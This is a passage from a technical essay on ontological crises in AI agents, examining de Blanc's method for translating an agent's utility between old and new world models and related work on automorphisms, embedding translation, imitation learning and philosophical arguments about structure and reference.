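The prediction φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The two models' sensor predictions should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

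De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. If p is certain of one outcome, D is minus the logarithm of the probability that q gives to that outcome. A prediction of ½ for something certain to happen therefore costs ln 2, or about 0.69. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

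Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. Those products are undefined in de Blanc's example, because A₀ has three rows and φ⁻¹ has four columns. The formula above follows his description in words instead.

### What the sensor terms do

In the lamp example, the sensor terms play the role that the reward played in the minimisation algorithm. The first calculation leaves the sensors out and uses the map that reads off the lamp, with a φ⁻¹ that sends *lit* to (on, on) or (on, off) with equal probability and treats *unlit* in the same way. Staying in (on, on) certainly leads to (on, on), but the prediction through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only ½, which is a loss of ln 2. The loss is the same for all four states and both actions, so the total is about 5.5. Predicting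 the old model through the new one adds no loss.

So a map can meet the transition condition exactly without scoring 0, because the criterion also penalises detail that the old model lacks. The indicator map and the two negated maps score 5.5 as well.

Suppose that a sensor shows *light* or *dark*, and that in the new model it responds to the lamp. The lamp map predicts its output perfectly. The indicator map gives *dark* probability 1 in the state (on, off), but the sensor shows *light* there, so the map's divergence is infinite. If the sensor responded to the indicator instead, the method would choose the indicator map. The result doesn't depend on which of the two the agent values.

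### A corridor with one location too few

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations, labelled here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. It can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations, labelled here 1 to 5.

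No map from the new corridor to the old one meets the transition condition exactly:

1. Moving left from 1 changes nothing. The only old location with that property is *a*, so φ(1) = *a*.
2. Moving right from 1 leads through 2, 3 and 4 to 5. The same moves from *a* lead to *b*, *c*, *d* and *d* again, so φ(4) = φ(5) = *d*.
3. Moving left from 5 leads to 4, so φ(4) must be the location to the left of *d*, which is *c*. This contradicts step 2.

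Stochastic maps don't help, because the only distribution over old locations that moving left leaves unchanged puts all its probability on *a*. The later steps follow as before.

Exact bisimulation fails even more thoroughly, because it matches no old location to any new one. If we put the corridors side by side and group locations by sensor output, the blocks are {*a*, 1}, {*d*, 5} and {*b*, *c*, 2, 3, 4}. Location 3 is the only one in the large block from which neither action reaches an end, so the algorithm splits that block into {*b*, 2}, {*c*, 4} and {3}. Moving right then takes *b* to *c* but 2 to 3, which separates *b* from 2, and moving left separates *c* from 4 in the same way. The next round separates *a* from 1 and *d* from 5, leaving each of the nine locations in its own block.

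The approximate criterion does much better. This is the φ that de Blanc reports, with the utilities that follow from it for his goal and for a different goal, being at *c*:

| New location | Old location under φ | Utility if the goal is *d* | Utility if the goal is *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | *b* 0.503, *c* 0.496 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | *c* | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | *d* | 1 | 0 |

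In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends *a* to 1 and *d* to 5. It sends *b* to 2 with probability 0.715 and to 3 with probability 0.270, and *c* to 4 with probability 0.715 and to 3 with probability 0.283. The small remainders go to location 1. A deterministic φ⁻¹ could reach only four of the five new locations, and the transitions into the missing one would have infinite divergence.

The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc considers the intuitive answer. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

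The sensors already reveal whether the agent is at the right end, which makes the result less impressive. Any φ that satisfies A₀φ = A₁ must send 5, and only 5, to *d*, so the dynamics contribute nothing to this translation. An agent with this goal could have defined its utility on its percepts and never faced an ontological crisis.

De Blanc also observes that both φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are close to identity matrices, so translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is fair for the old locations. An agent starting from *c*, for example, returns to *c* with probability 0.855 and lands on *b* with probability 0.142. (The paper prints 0.137 for the probability of landing on *a*, but multiplying the matrices gives 0.001, and the printed figure would make the column add up to more than 1.) It isn't true for location 3, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and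 goes to 2 and 4 with probabilities of about 0.36 each.

### A goal that the sensors can't show

The last column of the table is a harder test because the sensors can't distinguish *b* from *c*, so the translation of a goal at *c* depends on the dynamics. The printed φ gives location 4 a utility of 1 and location 3 a utility of about 0.5. Those values need a justification.

In the old corridor, *c* is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, location 3 is two steps from the left end and location 4 is one step from the right end, but no location is both. If the agent wanted to be at *c* because of a socket in the wall there, the socket could be at either location.

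One defence of the numbers from φ relies on a probability that is not part of the criterion. It assumes that the agent overlooked one of the three middle locations and that each is equally likely to be the one it missed. If it missed 2 or 3, then *c* is location 4, and if it missed 4, then *c* is location 3. The expected utilities are then ⅔ for location 4 and ⅓ for location 3. These are two thirds of the numbers from φ, 1 and ½, so they lead to the same choices. But if the agent had evidence that it missed location 4, location 3 should have utility 1 and location 4 should have 0, and φ would still give the numbers in the table.

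In this corridor the error would do little harm in the long run. The agent can't stand still in the middle, so even in the old model it could be at *c* at most every other step. With the translated utility, its best plan is to go back and forth between 3 and 4, which puts it at *c* every other step whichever of them is really *c*. If a third action let it stand still, and φ stayed the same, it would remain at 4 forever and never be at *c* if *c* was location 3.

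The difference between 0.496 and 0.503 means nothing. If we swap left and right throughout, the printed solution becomes another with the same score but with these two numbers exchanged.

### The search and its limits

De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score. It can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. He found several local optima and printed the best result of ten runs, but didn't describe the others. This matters more here than in most optimisation problems because each optimum is a different φ and may give the agent a different utility.

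Even the printed result is not quite a minimum. It scores about 6.88 under the criterion as he describes it, but the score falls to about 6.79 if we divide location 3 equally between *b* and *c*, send *b* to 2 with probability 0.71 and to 3 with probability 0.29, and treat *c* as its mirror image. The translated utilities barely change, so the incomplete search is harmless in this case.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it covers only a certain class of models, and warns that the computation is intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous. He also suggests that the agent might have a single model with utilities for only some states and generalise from those to the rest.

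De Blanc doesn't explain why he measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (2017), a paper on simplifying Markov chains, shows that an approximate form of bisimulation can justify an objective function based on this divergence, at least for deterministic maps. This gives some support for combining the two ideas, but de Blanc's maps are stochastic and run in both directions.

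### Responses and related proposals

In the most detailed reply, Colthurst (2013) thinks that the agent should not have to construct φ at all, because evidence strong enough to make it change its model would usually suggest a correspondence as well. Special relativity, for example, limited possible velocities and also supplied the rule for combining them. In the corridor, the evidence that revealed the fifth location might also show where it was. But this information would come too late for de Blanc's plan to have the translations ready before anyone switches the agent on.

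Colthurst's larger objection is to U∘φ itself. Suppose the old model has positions 0 to 9, the new one has positions 0 to 99, and φ divides by ten and rounds down. If the old utility equals the position, the new utility is a staircase with a jump at every tenth position. He would prefer a smooth slope such as x/10. He proposes defining a prior over utility functions and choosing the most probable one whose average over the new states that map to each old state equals the old utility. (For whole-number positions, x/10 averages 0.45 too high in each group, but adding a constant to the utility doesn't change the agent's choices.) The prior could favour smooth, symmetric or simple functions, but he stresses that the designer has to supply it.

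A commenter on de Blanc's post points out that his φ is stochastic, so the utility need not jump. The corridor example partly supports this. If *a* to *d* have utilities 1 to 4, the printed φ gives the new locations utilities of about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The middle value is new, but the steps are uneven, whereas a straight line would give 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. The criterion for choosing φ doesn't depend on the utility, so any smoothness in the new utility would be accidental.

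A later proposal, *REPL's and ELK*, does let the utility influence the map. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The proposal looks for a map F from the machine's states to a human's, so that the machine can use the human's utility function U. One can start from a machine state, predict the next state with the machine's model and translate the result with F, or translate first and predict with the human's model. If these two routes lead to human states h₁ and h₂, training minimises

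Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ|U(h₁) − U(h₂)|,

where Dist is a distance between human states and λ is a weight.

This isn't circular, because h₁ and h₂ are both states on which U already has a value. But the utility term doesn't help choose between exact maps. If F meets the transition condition exactly in a deterministic model, the routes always lead to the same state and both terms are 0, so all four lamp maps would score 0 unless observations distinguished them. Among imperfect maps, the term penalizes errors more if they change the utility. In the corridor, that could improve on a criterion that treats every wrong prediction alike. One commenter objects that the proposal assumes we already know how to find the state according to the machine or the human.

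Other work discusses ontological crises more than de Blanc's method for handling them. Demski and Garrabrant cite him for the problem in general. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* starts from the possibility that a change of model leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences. It represents preferences as a graph with an arrow for each comparison, repairs them by changing as few arrows as possible, and speculates about using such repairs when the world model changes.

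Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem and describes the literature since then as small and superficial. He argues that ontology identification is several problems of different difficulty, and distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in a goal's context. The corridor fits neither category neatly. The old four-location model was wrong about the corridor's length, and the five-location model is not a more detailed version of it, since no exact map leads back to the old model.

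## When do the dynamics allow only one correspondence?

When two models are isomorphic, the number of maps that meet de Blanc's requirements depends on the models' symmetries.

The relevant symmetries are automorphisms, rearrangements of a model's states that leave its dynamics unchanged. Leaving every state in place is always an automorphism. Let φ be an isomorphism from the new model to the old. If α is an automorphism of the old model, applying φ and then α also gives an isomorphism. Conversely, if φ′ is any isomorphism from the new model to the old, undoing φ and then applying φ′ takes old states to old states and preserves the dynamics, so it is an automorphism, and each choice of φ′ gives a different one. So there are exactly as many isomorphisms as automorphisms of the old model.

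### A ring and a corridor

In a ring of n cells numbered from 0 to n − 1, *clockwise* moves the agent from cell i to cell i + 1, and from the last cell back to cell 0. *Anticlockwise* does the reverse. An automorphism α has to satisfy α(i + 1) = α(i) + 1, counting round the ring, so α(0) determines the rest of α. The ring's automorphisms are therefore its n rotations.

If the new model is also a ring of n cells, n correspondences are possible, and all of them predict the result of every move correctly. An agent that picks one at random has a 1 in n chance of picking the right one. If its utility is 1 at cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, it can end up trying to reach any cell of the new ring.

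Different rotations can give the same translated utility. Suppose n is 12 and the utility is 1 in every even-numbered cell. Rotating the ring by an even number of cells leaves this utility unchanged, so the twelve maps give only two different translations. In general, the number of different translated utilities is the number of automorphisms divided by the number that leave the utility unchanged.

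Ravindran and Barto's definition of an automorphism also requires equal rewards, so it includes only the harmless automorphisms. They point out that a square grid with the goal in one corner is isomorphic to the same grid with the goal in any other corner. This helps with planning, because solving one of these problems solves them all. But suppose an agent wants to be in the north-east corner of an empty grid. If actions may be renamed, the grid has eight automorphisms, and only two of them keep that corner in place. The dynamics therefore allow any of the four corners to correspond to the one the agent wants.

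One landmark is enough to leave only one correspondence for the ring. If the agent's sensors detect a door in one cell, and both models include the door, φ has to map the door's cell in one model to the door's cell in the other, and only one rotation does that. The landmark can also be part of the dynamics, such as an icy cell where *clockwise* fails with probability 0.1.

Two corridors of equal length match in exactly one way, even without a landmark, as long as the correspondence preserves action names. The left end of a corridor is the only cell where moving left changes nothing, so every automorphism leaves it in place. Every other cell is reached from the left end by moving right, so those cells stay in place too.

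If actions may be renamed, as homomorphisms allow, the mirror image is also a valid correspondence. It reverses the corridor and exchanges *left* with *right*, so "be at the right end" becomes "be at the left end". Renaming also doubles the number of correspondences for the ring to 2n, and adding a door reduces this to two. In the ring of twelve cells with a door at cell 0, the agent could no longer tell cell 3 from cell 9. A second landmark would fix this unless it was at cell 6, directly opposite the door.

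De Blanc avoids the mirror image by keeping the actions the same in both models. That is reasonable when only the model changes, but not if someone also replaces the agent's motors.

### The case for optimism

Rings and corridors are unusually symmetric. In 1963, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that almost all finite graphs have only the trivial automorphism, which moves nothing. A graph here is a set of points with lines between some of them, and "almost all" means that the proportion approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

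A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose we draw a line between each pair of n points with probability ½. Exchanging two points preserves the graph only if each of the other n − 2 points has lines to both or to neither, which happens with probability (½)^(n−2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so with 20 points the expected number of exchanges that preserve the graph is 190/2¹⁸, about 0.0007. The full proof also has to cover rearrangements that move more than two points.

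A world model contains more detail than a graph because its transitions have probabilities. If no two states have the same probability of staying put under even one action, the model has no non-trivial automorphism. So two detailed models of the same size may well match in only one way, if they match at all.

Unlike random graphs, world models often contain interchangeable parts, such as identical coins or identical rooms around a courtyard. Exchanging two coins is harmless unless the agent cares about one of them in particular, perhaps because it was a gift.

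Near-symmetries are also a problem for an agent that learns its model from experience. Suppose *clockwise* fails on the icy cell with probability 0.01. The dynamics then allow only one correspondence, but the agent has to make 100 clockwise moves from that cell, on average, to see one failure. Until then, all twelve rotations fit its experience almost equally well.

### A finer model can match in several ways without any symmetry

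The theorem on graphs also says nothing about the usual ontological crisis, in which the new model is finer than the old. A map onto a smaller model first groups the new states into blocks and then matches the blocks with old states. The groupings that matter are the partitions that meet the transition condition and whose reduced model is isomorphic to the old one. Each of them can be matched with the old model in as many ways as the old model has automorphisms, so

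number of maps = number of suitable partitions × number of automorphisms of the old model.

When the two models have the same number of states, the only possible partition keeps every state separate. The lamp example has two suitable partitions, one by lamp and one by indicator. The old model also has two automorphisms, because swapping *lit* and *unlit* leaves its dynamics unchanged. Combining each partition with each automorphism gives the four maps found earlier.

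Extra detail can remove every symmetry of the new model without removing any of these maps. Suppose the lamp's casing can be hot or cool. Whatever the agent does, the probability that the casing is hot at the next step is 0.7 if the lamp and indicator are both on, 0.6 if only the lamp is on, 0.2 if only the indicator is on and 0.1 if neither is. This model has eight states, and its only automorphism is the identity. If the agent always stays, the lamp and indicator never change, so how often the casing is hot identifies which of the four combinations they are in. But the casing doesn't affect either light, so all four maps still meet the transition condition.

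Two maps remain even after we also remove the old model's symmetry. Suppose that in the old model *flip* turns an unlit lamp on with probability 0.9 and always turns a lit one off, and that in the new model the lamp and the indicator each follow this rule independently. The negated maps now fail because *lit* and *unlit* behave differently, but the lamp map and the indicator map both pass.

### A third action

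Return to the basic example, in which *flip* always works and there is no casing. Now add an action, *tap*, that changes only the indicator. The old model also has to predict what *tap* does to its single bit, and this prediction determines which maps survive:

| Old model's prediction for *tap* | Maps that meet the transition condition |
|---|---|
| The bit stays the same | Lamp on, lamp off |
| The bit flips | Indicator on, indicator off |
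| The bit flips with probability ½ | None |

So the dynamics can determine whether the bit corresponds to the lamp or the indicator. The result depends on what the old model predicted, and how far we should trust it depends on where that prediction came from. If the agent had often tapped the switch and seen the bit stay the same, this is good evidence that the bit followed the lamp. But the agent might never have used *tap*, and its model's default prediction might have been that unfamiliar actions change nothing. The transition condition would then match the bit to the lamp because of that default. If the default had been that every action on the switch flips the bit, the condition would have matched it to the indicator.

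Renaming actions weakens the test again. If the old model predicts that *tap* doesn't change the bit, "lit" could also mean that the lamp and indicator agree, or that they differ. The old model's *flip* would then correspond to the new model's *tap*, the only action that changes whether they agree.

### Imitating a different body

Researchers have tried to match structures without paired examples in several fields, and their results give some idea of how often structure is enough. One case is imitation learning, where an agent learns a task by copying an expert. If the expert has a different body, its states and actions can't be compared directly with the agent's. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, compare distances within each system instead. Their method uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, whose square is

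min_u Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² × u(x, y) × u(x′, y′).

Here x and x′ are state-action pairs that the expert visits, y and y′ are pairs that the agent visits, and u(x, y) is the weight that matches x with y. The sum runs over all choices of the four pairs. It is 0 if u matches the two sets by an isometry, so that every distance within one set equals the corresponding distance within the other. If we measured distance in steps around the ring of twelve cells, all 24 rotations and reflections would give a sum of 0.

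Fickinger and colleagues prove that minimising this distance gives a policy isometric to an optimal one. The theorem assumes that some pair of isometries, one for states and one for actions, preserves the transitions, rewards and starting probabilities. The agent never uses its own reward, but the guarantee depends on that reward matching the expert's. A policy isometric to an optimal one may still be bad.

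In one test the agent's maze was a mirror image of the expert's, and the agent solved it after a single demonstration. The ambiguity was harmless there because every policy isometric to an optimal one was also optimal. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker imitating a running cheetah learned to move forwards or backwards depending on the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. As in the mirrored corridor, reversing the direction of travel leaves distances unchanged. Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy, but someone who knows that the goal is to run forwards still has to choose among the results.

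The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an alternative for when some matching pairs are available. These pairs would act like the door in the ring.

In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) get more information from demonstrations. They look for a reduction, a map between MDPs that preserves transitions where the expert acts optimally, and under which an action maps to an optimal action only if it is itself optimal. Their algorithm needs demonstrations of the same tasks in both systems, but these can differ in speed and starting point, and nobody has to label which moments correspond. One neural network learns the map while a second is trained to distinguish translated transitions from real ones. The map also has to reproduce what the experts did in the agent's own system.

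Kim and colleagues expect fewer maps to fit as the number of shared tasks grows. In the ring, demonstrations of going to cell 3 in both models would leave one rotation, or two maps if actions may be renamed. On three pairs of simulated systems for which they knew the correct map, their method's average error was 0.06 to 0.18, compared with 0.72 to 5.12 for the best earlier method on each pair. This is good evidence that unpaired demonstrations can determine a map. But the demonstrations in the agent's own system show what counts as success there, and an agent in an ontological crisis has no such demonstrations for its new model.

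### Translating between text embeddings

The most striking results come from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of passages. Two embedding models usually give the same passage very different numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between such models without seeing the same passage embedded by both. They trained their method, vec2vec, on a separate set of a million passages for each model. It has three main requirements:

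1. Translated embeddings should look like real ones from the target model.
2. Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
3. Translation should preserve similarities between embeddings.

The researchers then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether each was closest, out of 8,192 candidates, to the target model's embedding of the same passage. Across twenty directed pairs of models, 82% to 100% were. Six of these pairs are weak evidence, because the two models were built on the same earlier network and their untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time. For the other fourteen, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched, so vec2vec had found a real correspondence.

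The similarities were essential. Dropping the third requirement for one pair reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%. Accuracy for the same pair also depended on the amount of data, rising from 1% with 10,000 embeddings from the source model to 81% with 50,000.

Translation was much less reliable when the data or the models differed more. On medical records, which differ greatly from the encyclopedia text used for training, accuracy fell to 1% in both directions for one pair of models but stayed at 100% for another. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

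Training was also unstable. In a test with fifteen random starts, fourteen runs reached 80% accuracy for related models, but only three did for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues therefore report the best of several starts. They could measure accuracy because they could embed the same passages with both models, but an agent translating its utility has no comparable set of correct matches to check against.

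In a follow-up, Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, calls the original method expensive and unstable and replaces it with a simpler one:

1. Sort the embeddings on each side into about twenty clusters.
2. Match the clusters by comparing the similarities between them.
3. Use the matched clusters to pair embeddings roughly, and fit a rotation to those pairs.
4. Improve the rotation by repeatedly matching nearby embeddings and fitting it again.

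The method combines thirty runs of the first two steps to reduce errors. It reached 96% to 100% accuracy on all twenty pairs and took under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

Twenty clusters can be matched in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Dar conjectures that the similarities contain enough information to identify the right matching. This is the same argument from asymmetry, and the results support it for text. One pair of models needed thirty clusters, and even then some runs converged to a worse solution with about 90% accuracy.

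Both methods assume that the two sides are similar in many ways. The passages on each side came from the same collection, and Dar also assumes that a rotation relates the two sets of embeddings. Jha and colleagues assume that the passages are in the same language and that the models share a type of input and a training objective. These conditions suit models that represent the same things in about the same detail, but they are less likely to hold when a new world model represents distinctions that the old one doesn't.

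Researchers disagree about why the translation works. Jha and colleagues explain it with a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data converge on a shared model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects this explanation. One of its objections is that the underlying events are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

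JEPAs are networks that learn from pairs of inputs treated as views of the same thing. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that two JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data provably learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. If each pair instead consists of altered copies of one observation, the representation is specific to that kind of data. Even when the condition holds, someone still has to find the rotation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two sets of embeddings are irregular enough for only one rotation to match them.

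## Can behaviour or structure fix a value-relevant distinction that nobody supplied?

The lamp example left four maps because nothing in the old model determined whether its one bit stood for the lamp or the indicator. One might hope that a better definition of behaviour would settle the matter. A general argument suggests that it can't:

1. Any rule defined from a model's structure alone treats two states alike if an automorphism exchanges them.
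2. Partition refinement adds only distinctions that follow from the initial partition and the dynamics.
3. So if people value a difference that neither appears in the supplied labels nor follows from them, refinement loses it.

A label here is anything that someone attaches to the states before the algorithm runs, such as a reward or a sensor output.

### How far each step holds

The claim about automorphisms has a short proof. Let F be a rule that gives every state a number and ignores the states' names. If we rename each state s as α(s), the rule must give α(s) the number that it gave s. But if α is an automorphism, the renamed model is the model we started with, in which α(s) already had a number of its own. The two numbers must agree, so

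F(α(s)) = F(s).

In the basic version of the new lamp model, every pair of the four states has an automorphism that swaps them. A utility defined only from that model's structure would therefore be the same for all four states, and the agent would have no reason to do anything.

This proof excludes nothing in a model whose only automorphism is the identity, such as the lamp model with the hot or cool casing. Each of that model's eight states has a structural description that fits no other state, so a rule can refer to any of them without using names. A rule can therefore define any of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the states into good and bad. The structure doesn't indicate which division is right, so whoever writes the rule makes that choice.

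The claim about refinement follows from the way the algorithm splits blocks. The algorithm can still find distinctions that are absent from the labels, as long as they help to predict the labels. That is why it separated *x* from *z* by temperature when we started from the vase, but never separated a whole vase from a cracked one when we started from warmth.

Refinement can therefore merge states that the proof about automorphisms does not require it to merge. Starting from warmth, it merges *w* with *x*, although no automorphism exchanges them. The structure distinguishes the two states, but refinement ignores the difference because it is irrelevant to warmth.

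However, an agent could keep every state separate instead of using the coarsest partition. It would then still represent the difference that people value, but, like the lamp agent, it would have no utility for either side.

The utility itself can serve as the label on the old model, but on the new model the agent can only use labels that don't depend on the utility, mainly the actions and the sensor outputs.

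### Different pasts, same future

Suppose a gallery owns a painting and a perfect copy that no test will ever tell apart from it. One hangs on the wall and the other is in storage. The action *swap* exchanges them and *stay* leaves them in place. The gallery's model has two states, *original* and *copy*, named after the picture on the wall. It has the same dynamics as the old lamp model, and its sensors show the same thing in both states, so an automorphism exchanges the two states. Any rule based only on structure and sensors therefore gives them equal utility. Yet many people would care which picture they were seeing.

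Suppose a woman promises a dying friend, with nobody else present, that she will read a certain poem at his grave. From the state *promised*, the action *keep* leads to *kept* and *break* leads to *broken*. Neither action leaves a trace, even in her own memory, so every later action has the same effects in *kept* as in *broken*. Refinement therefore leaves the two states in the same block, whether it starts from the sensor readings or from a single block.

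Only *keep* leads from *promised* to *kept*, so the model's structure distinguishes the two states by their pasts, and the failure here is not due to an automorphism. Bisimulation misses the difference because it compares only where the states lead, not how the agent reached them.

A criterion based on past transitions, such as backward kinematic inseparability, would keep *kept* and *broken* apart, because different actions lead to them. It would also separate the states in which she walked to the grave from those in which she took the bus, if the model records how she got there. In the gallery, it would separate *original* from *copy*, but we couldn't use it to tell which was which, because the automorphism still exchanges them. We could identify the original from the past only if the model went back to when someone made the copy.

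Adding history to the state, so that the description of the present includes "she broke her promise", isn't enough to preserve the distinction. The enlarged states still have the same future, so refinement merges them again unless they have different labels. The designer has to specify that this part of the record matters and that keeping the promise is better. With two possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 action sequences to consider after ten steps. Levine's utility functions on whole trajectories can express a preference for kept promises, as can a reward for the action *keep* in the state *promised*, but in both cases a person supplies the distinction.

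Such cases may hardly ever arise. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible, so two different pasts never produce exactly the same present, and a visit to a grave at least disturbs the air. If those disturbances ever affect a sensor, however slightly, refinement will separate *kept* from *broken*, but it will also separate states by every other movement of the air. The difference the woman cared about will be one of an enormous number of differences, and the agent has no utility for any of them.

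### Newman's objection to Russell

Since the 1920s, philosophers have argued about what structure can determine. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know the unperceived parts of the world only by their structure. For instance, when we hear two notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes differ in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is in itself.

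The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He defined two collections as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one are paired with related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Newman pointed out that it is meaningless to speak of a collection's structure until someone specifies a relation between its members.

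If Russell is right, all we can say about the unperceived world is that *some* relation gives it a certain structure W. But this is true of any collection of the right size. We can match the dots in a drawing of W to the members of the collection in any way we like, one dot to each member, and call two members related if a line joins their dots. That relation has the structure W. So when we say the world has this structure, we say only how many things it contains.

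Newman considered whether Russell could exclude relations like this one as "fictitious" because they are only lists of pairs. He answered that it is easy to find a relation that links the same pairs without being a mere list. Once we have used the known structure to name four events, say *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links *a* to each of the others and none of those to one another. This relation is trivial but real, so Russell would have to insist that the relation also be important. Newman thought this hopeless, since we would be comparing the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect.

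He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity, meaning roughly that two events happen next to each other or overlap. He also saw that if we can know one non-structural thing about the world, a critic can fairly ask why we can't know others.

Newman's argument doesn't apply to the dynamics of an agent's models. *Heat* is the same action of the same body in both models, so the agent can't choose which transitions count as *heat*. In Newman's terms, the agent knows this relation directly. That is why only one of the sixteen maps worked in the heated room, whereas under Newman's argument any one-to-one pairing between collections of equal size would have worked. Renaming actions weakens the constraint but doesn't remove it, since a homomorphism can only match actions that the models already have.

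Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the dispute that correspond to this difference. On the first, we know only that some relations or other exist, which amounts to a claim about the number of objects. On the second, we know the world's structure up to isomorphism, which is far from trivial but leaves open which objects stand in those relations. An agent that knows its new model's dynamics has this second, richer kind of knowledge but still doesn't know the identity of the states.

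The parallel is closer for the property that the agent values. The old lamp model's whole description of *lit* is that there is some property L such that *flip* always changes whether a state has L, and *stay* never does. Philosophers call a statement of this form, with "there is some property" in place of a name, a Ramsey sentence. The agent knows what it values only by this description, and four properties in the new model fit it.

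Sensors can rule out some of the possible maps between models. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists, among common misreadings of Newman, the idea that a theory's Ramsey sentence specifies only how many things exist. The sentence also requires the theory to fit what we observe, and this requirement let de Blanc's method use a sensor to choose among the four lamp maps. But Newman's problem still applies in full where a difference never affects observation, or affects it in ways that the old model didn't connect with its utility.

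### Putnam's permutations and Lewis's natural properties

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language, known as the model-theoretic argument. A simple version in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) starts with any rearrangement of the objects in the world, such as one that exchanges the lamp with the vase. We can reinterpret "the lamp" to refer to the vase, and "is lit" to apply to anything whose partner is lit. "The lamp is lit" is then true exactly when the vase's partner is lit. That partner is the lamp, so the sentence is true under the same conditions as before. If we reinterpret every word in this way, all our sentences keep their truth values, so even a complete list of true sentences can't determine what the words refer to.

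Putnam could use any rearrangement of objects because he reinterpreted the relations along with the names. If the relations have to stay as they are, only automorphisms, the rearrangements that preserve those relations, keep the truth of every sentence. An agent with fixed actions therefore faces much less ambiguity than Putnam's speaker, and in a corridor it faces none.

An obvious reply to Putnam is that causes fix reference, so "lamp" refers to lamps because lamps cause us to say it. Putnam answered that this only adds more sentences to the theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this answer misunderstands the proposal. The causal constraint requires that words actually stand in the causal relation to things, not that our sentences about causes come out true. The agent's case supports Lewis, because a wire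 from the lamp to a sensor carries its signal whether or not the agent's model describes the wire.

Lewis's own solution was that some properties are more natural than others. Green things resemble one another in a way that things which are "green if examined before the year 2100 and blue otherwise" do not. Among the interpretations that fit what we say, the right one assigns the more natural properties to our words.

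This could help a great deal with translation. Suppose the new lamp model also records the colour of the wall, which is one of ten and never changes. *Flip* then exchanges the forty states in twenty pairs, and the agent may choose which state in each pair counts as lit. That gives 2²⁰ maps, or more than a million. Nearly all of them are bizarre because what counts as lit depends on the wall colour. For example, a map might go by the lamp when the wall is red and by the indicator when it is blue. A preference for natural properties would leave only the four familiar maps, and perhaps only two if "off" is a less natural property than "on".

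But the lamp and the indicator are equally natural, so Lewis's criterion gives no reason to prefer one. It may also rank the wrong property higher. In Lewis's theory the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge and mass, and being an original painting or a kept promise is very far from those. Naturalness also isn't part of the dynamics, so an agent that relies on it needs somebody to provide a ranking of properties.

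### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who study neural networks have run into the same difficulty in practice. They often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. According to the theory of causal abstraction, it does if we can match the algorithm's intermediate variables with something inside the network, so that changing either has the corresponding effect on the output. The usual test goes as follows:

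1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Use an alignment map to rewrite the network's internal activity in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source run into the base run, convert the result back into network activity and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its output is the one that the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

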